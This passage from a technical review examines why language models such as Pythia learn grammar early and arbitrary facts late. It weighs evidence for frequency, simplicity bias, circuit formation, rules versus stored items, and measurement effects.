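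Li and colleagues linked the phases to abilities by comparing Pythia's answers with those of a program that looks up the longest matching word sequence in the training text. The two matched most closely near the end of the expansion. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly during compression, while accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved in both phases. Li and colleagues suggest that the model learns short word sequences during expansion and longer-range relations during compression.

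The timing fits that account, but compression may not be what makes recall possible. TriviaQA requires the model to produce an answer, so a slow rise in the probability of right answers can appear as a late jump in accuracy. The strongest directions also don't seem to hold the knowledge. Removing the top ten barely changed the 1-billion-parameter Pythia's accuracy on the science questions (from 84% to 85%), while keeping only those ten reduced it to 23%, about the level of guessing. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

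*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) measured RankMe separately for each task. In small transformers trained on tasks such as sorting and multiplication, the activations for every hard task collapsed and began to recover before accuracy reached 50%. The same order held for a logical deduction task in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, where the activations collapsed at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, while accuracy was still zero at step 10,000 and only 24% at step 50,000. Activations for all the other benchmarks also collapsed within the first 256 steps. Changes this early would precede any skill learned late, so the order doesn't show that the collapse and recovery help produce the skill. Among tasks of similar difficulty, RankMe didn't predict which the model would learn first.

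These studies describe what changes and when. At least five explanations could account for why grammar scores come first and the rest takes longer.

### Frequency

Almost every sentence exercises grammar, while a given fact appears rarely. For a rough estimate of the difference, consider Pythia, which trains on batches of about 2.1 million tokens. Suppose that sentences average 20 tokens, that one in three has a verb whose form visibly agrees with its subject, and that mentions of a fact are spread evenly over the 143,000 training steps.

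| Rough estimate | Per step | First 1,000 steps | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of visible agreement | 35,000 | 35 million | 5 billion |
| A fact with 10,000 mentions | 0.07 | 70 | 10,000 |
| A fact with 100 mentions | 0.0007 | 0.7 | 100 |

The rarest item in the table appears once every 1,430 steps. Between mentions, the model trains on about 50 million examples of grammatical agreement and forgets part of what it learned from the last mention.

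If frequency causes the order, changing the frequencies should change what a model learns and when. Several experiments covered earlier found that it does. Models could no longer answer questions when researchers removed the relevant documents, and small models recalled biographies only once these made up enough of the training mixture. Evening out how often countries were mentioned nearly removed the phase in which models chose the more familiar country.

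Li and colleagues tested how frequency affects the geometric phases in a much simpler model, a linear network that sorts inputs into classes. When some classes were more common than others, the network separated the common ones first. Its representation then expanded, and the rare classes separated last, during compression. The compression phase occurred only when class frequencies were uneven and the network had fewer internal dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, because word frequencies are very uneven and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions in the activation vectors.

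Frequency alone can't explain the delay. In the biography experiments, when most of the training mixture was web text, a small model recalled almost nothing even after thousands of exposures per person. Making some people more common than others also shortened the initial plateau. Nor can rarity explain why a feature for prepositions became important for agreement so late, since prepositions are some of the most common words in English.

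### Simple statistics first

Training may also fit simple patterns before complex ones. The simplest statistic of a text is how often each word occurs. The frequencies of word pairs are more complex, and those of longer sequences are more complex still. An $n$-gram model predicts each word by counting what followed the previous $n-1$ words in the training text.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared 1,418 language model checkpoints with n-gram models. The checkpoints covered three architectures and sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and were tested on about 78,000 words in sentences that weren't in the training text. During training, the language models' log probabilities became most similar first to those based on single-word frequencies, then to those based on word pairs,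 and so on up to five-word sequences. As they became more similar to the predictions based on longer sequences, they became less similar to those based on shorter ones, especially in large models.

A regression on word frequency, five-word sequences and similarity in meaning to the context explained 86% to 98% of the variation in log probability at its best point. After the first steps of training, it always explained at least half, even in the largest models. Ge and colleagues used another method and found the early part of this sequence in Pythia, whose predictions approached the true distributions of single words and word pairs before most features had formed. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) had reported a similar pattern for single words and pairs.

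The number of tokens a model has processed doesn't fully determine when it enters these phases. Pythia models process 2 million tokens per step. Models trained on about 0.5 million per step generally reached the phases in fewer steps, and so with less than a quarter as much text. The training text and settings also differed, so this comparison doesn't show what caused the difference.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, offer a theory of why networks learn in stages. It is easiest to follow in a two-layer network without nonlinear functions. Suppose all the weights start at a tiny size $\epsilon$, and let $s_k$ measure how strongly pattern $k$ in the inputs correlates with the right outputs. At first, the weights for that pattern grow exponentially:

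$$w_k(t) \approx \epsilon\, e^{s_k t}, \qquad t_k \approx \frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{s_k}$$

where $t_k$ is the time at which they reach a size of about 1. Take $\epsilon = 0.001$ and two patterns with strengths of 1 and 0.5. The weights for the stronger pattern reach 1 at time 6.9, when those for the weaker pattern are still only 0.03. The network then behaves as if it had a single hidden unit, whatever its real size, and the loss stays on a plateau until the weaker pattern has grown. Mathematicians call such a point a saddle, because the gradient there is close to zero although a lower loss is within reach. Training moves from one saddle to the next, and each move adds a unit to the solution the network is using.

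In this theory, a solution is simple if it needs few units, such as neurons or attention heads. That isn't the same as depending on a short word sequence, so the order that Michaelov and colleagues observed doesn't follow from the theory. The theory also overlaps with the frequency explanation, since a pattern that appears more often usually has a larger $s_k$. In a simplified form of attention, the stages instead arise because random differences in the starting weights let one head grow before the others. The detailed analysis covers small networks, not the pretraining of language models.

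*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) shows that networks can prefer a simple feature even when it is no more useful than complex ones. In artificial data and composite images, a simple feature and more complex ones each predicted the label perfectly, but the networks used only the simple one. Scrambling the simple feature reduced their performance to chance, while scrambling the complex ones left it perfect. No one has shown the same preference for grammar over facts in a language model.

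This explanation accounts well for some of the order within grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the word just before the verb is singular, so short sequences favour "is", and a model needs longer ones to get the agreement right. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia did learn agreement across an intervening clause later than simpler cases. But "The capital of France is Paris" is also a short sequence, and a model could learn it like any other phrase if the training text repeats it often enough in the same form. Simplicity therefore predicts a delay mainly for facts whose wording varies or whose subject and answer are far apart.

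### Circuits that must form first

Recall may start late because a model can't benefit much from training on facts until its recall circuit works. If so, supplying a missing part of the circuit should remove the delay. Zucchet and colleagues supplied attention patterns from a fully trained model, and the delay disappeared. This is the best evidence for the explanation, although it comes from small models trained on invented biographies.

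Ge and colleagues found that features in ordinary Pythia models also appeared in an order that fits this explanation. When a text contains "Zorgon" followed by "leadership", and "Zorgon" appears again later, an induction mechanism raises the probability of "leadership". This requires information about which word came before each earlier word. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, features that respond to the preceding word appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The order alone doesn't prove that one set of features caused the other, and the long gap suggests that something else also delayed the induction features.

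The skill tests are weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because Liu and colleagues found that some combined tasks emerged before one or both of their component tasks.

Billa found that activations collapsed most in the layers nearest the output, in all 32 combinations of task and model size tested layer by layer. In one model trained on modular arithmetic, RankMe fell to a minimum of 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last. These results complicate the idea that a network builds upwards from simple parts in early layers. Billa suggests that the last layers adapt first because they receive the strongest error signal. But a collapse in dimension doesn't necessarily mean that a useful feature has formed, and a last layer that only has to separate a few answers may not need many dimensions.

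Once a recall circuit works for names in general, it should help the model recall every fact that depends on it. A missing circuit therefore can't explain why recall keeps improving for hundreds of billions of tokens after the circuit starts working.

### Rules and separate items

One rule can cover many cases, but a model has to store arbitrary facts one by one. For example, 1,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs form a million pairs. To make every pair agree, a model needs to know whether each noun is plural, which takes about 1,000 bits, as well as the two forms of each verb and one rule. Storing the birthplaces of 1,000 people, drawn at random from 200 cities, takes about 7,600 bits, and each bit is useful only in text about one person. The model can't compress this list, because knowing one person's birthplace doesn't help predict another's.

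This explanation predicts that a model will learn a rule faster than an arbitrary list, even if both appear equally often. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly in a language model. In the work on storage capacity, models first used their capacity for whatever lowered the loss most, which supports part of the argument. But that work compared invented biographies with web text, which contains facts as well as rules. Zhang and colleagues' theory is related, because a rule may need fewer units than a long list, but they didn't compare the two.

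The crosscoder results suggest that Pythia began with a list of frequent cases and became more general later. At 1 billion tokens, it relied on detectors for particular words such as "woman". It also seems to have learned agreement with irregular plurals such as "women" before agreement across intervening clauses. A model has to store each irregular plural separately, but it can store common ones quickly because they appear so often. These results contradict the simplest version of the explanation, that a model learns grammar early because it finds the rule early. The value of a rule may therefore explain the end result of training better than it explains the early rise in grammar scores.

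### Effects of the measure

Part of the order comes from how researchers measure learning. Changing the threshold for counting something as learned can reorder the same learning curves, and exact-match tests give no credit for partial progress. In Billa's experiments, the log probability of the right answer passed the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. At that midpoint, accuracy was typically between 0% and 15%.

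Probes also succeeded before the models did. In a model with 85 million parameters, a probe could predict 77% of the tokens in a reversed list of five digits at a checkpoint where the model never produced the whole list correctly. But the model was held to a stricter standard, because it had to get every token right. If each token were right 77% of the time, independently of the others, the whole list would be right only 27% of the time, so the gap is real but much smaller than the raw figures suggest. A linear probe can also learn part of such a task from an untrained network.

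Much of the gap between probes and answers in grammar comes from the output vectors. *Learning to Read Out* reports that by step 512 in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, a probe could identify almost perfectly whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. Output vectors from intermediate checkpoints did no better on the same activations, so the model hadn't yet encoded the information in a form they could use. The output vectors were clearly behind, however, at predicting words in general. Replacing the 1-billion-parameter model's output vectors at step 256 with those from step 1,000 lowered its loss on Wikipedia text by 1.50, without changing the activations.

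The same study also compared models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the learning rate of their output vectors. Each fourfold increase in this rate halved the number of steps before the typical output feature peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. A probe could read from the models' activations how common the next word would be, but the model with the lowest rate took until step 2,048 to express this information in its output, while the others took until step 1,024. Final losses differed by at most 0.06. The date at which a model's answers show that it has learned something can therefore shift even when the finished models are about equally good.

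These effects don't remove the gap between grammar and facts. The delay in the output vectors mostly affects the first few percent of training, and recall of facts keeps improving long after that. Correcting for this delay would also make grammar appear earlier. Exact-match scoring, however, makes facts seem to be learned later than they are, so a fair comparison would need the same kind of score for both.

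### Compatible explanations with unequal support

These explanations are compatible, and some depend on each other. Counting 35,000 agreement examples per step is right only if each example helps the model with all the others, which requires the model to represent plural nouns as a group. While it still has separate detectors for "woman" and "vans", an example with one noun helps little with another, so the relevant count is how often each noun appears. Generalization therefore increases the effective frequency of grammar that is already common. Learning one arbitrary fact doesn't help the model learn another in this way, except through the circuit they share.

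| Explanation | Tests that changed the data or training | Evidence that rests on correlation or argument |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Removing documents, changing the share of biographies, evening out mentions of entities | Links between mentions and recall across facts |
| Simple statistics first | Equally useful simple and complex features, but not in language models | The order in which predictions match longer word sequences |
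| Circuits first | Supplying attention patterns from a trained model, with invented biographies | The order of features and combined skills in natural pretraining |
| Rules and separate items | No direct comparison at equal frequency | Counts of bits, theory of simple networks |
| The measure | Changing the learning rate of output vectors | Gaps between probes, log probabilities and accuracy |

The frequency explanation has the strongest support, because researchers changed how often language models saw facts in training and recall changed too. But most of those experiments tested whether a model learned particular facts, not whether it would still learn grammar first if facts were as common. The evidence for the circuit explanation is almost as direct but comes from a more artificial setting. The claim that models learn simple statistics first holds most consistently across real models,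 but researchers have done the least to test whether this causes the delay.

### Why facts and abstract concepts may be late for different reasons

Models learn arbitrary facts late mainly because they have few chances to learn them. For example, a model can learn a minor poet's birthplace only from the rare passages that mention it, because nothing else in the text implies it.

A general feature for prepositions or plural nouns gains influence late, possibly because simpler features already give the right answer most of the time. Rarity can't be the reason, since such words occur in every batch. If a model gives the right word a probability $p$, the error signal for that word's score is $1 - p$. A model that guesses evenly between "is" and "are" has $p = 0.5$. Once word-specific detectors have raised $p$ to 0.95, the signal is only a tenth as strong, and a more general feature has little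 left to improve. It can still grow, though slowly, if it helps with the remaining errors, such as those on rare nouns or in long sentences.

Other abstract representations develop late in a similar way. In Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial data, representing truth lowered the loss far less than memorizing the facts did. Similarly, when a model has to predict which of two countries is larger, comparing their areas helps only where choosing the more familiar country gives the wrong answer. In these cases the model may have plenty of relevant text but gain little from changing its method.

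The two kinds of delay need different remedies. Mentioning an arbitrary fact more often should help a model learn it, as it did in the experiments with biographies. Repeating the same sentences would help less with an abstract concept, because the model's existing shortcut already handles them, so examples on which the shortcut fails should help more. This fits Li and Webb's finding that more varied training led transformers to represent patterns abstractly, although that training used artificial sequences.

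World maps probably involve both kinds of delay. The exact position of a small town is close to an arbitrary fact. Working out a direction from the map requires a further mechanism, which may help little as long as most texts about a place state where it is.
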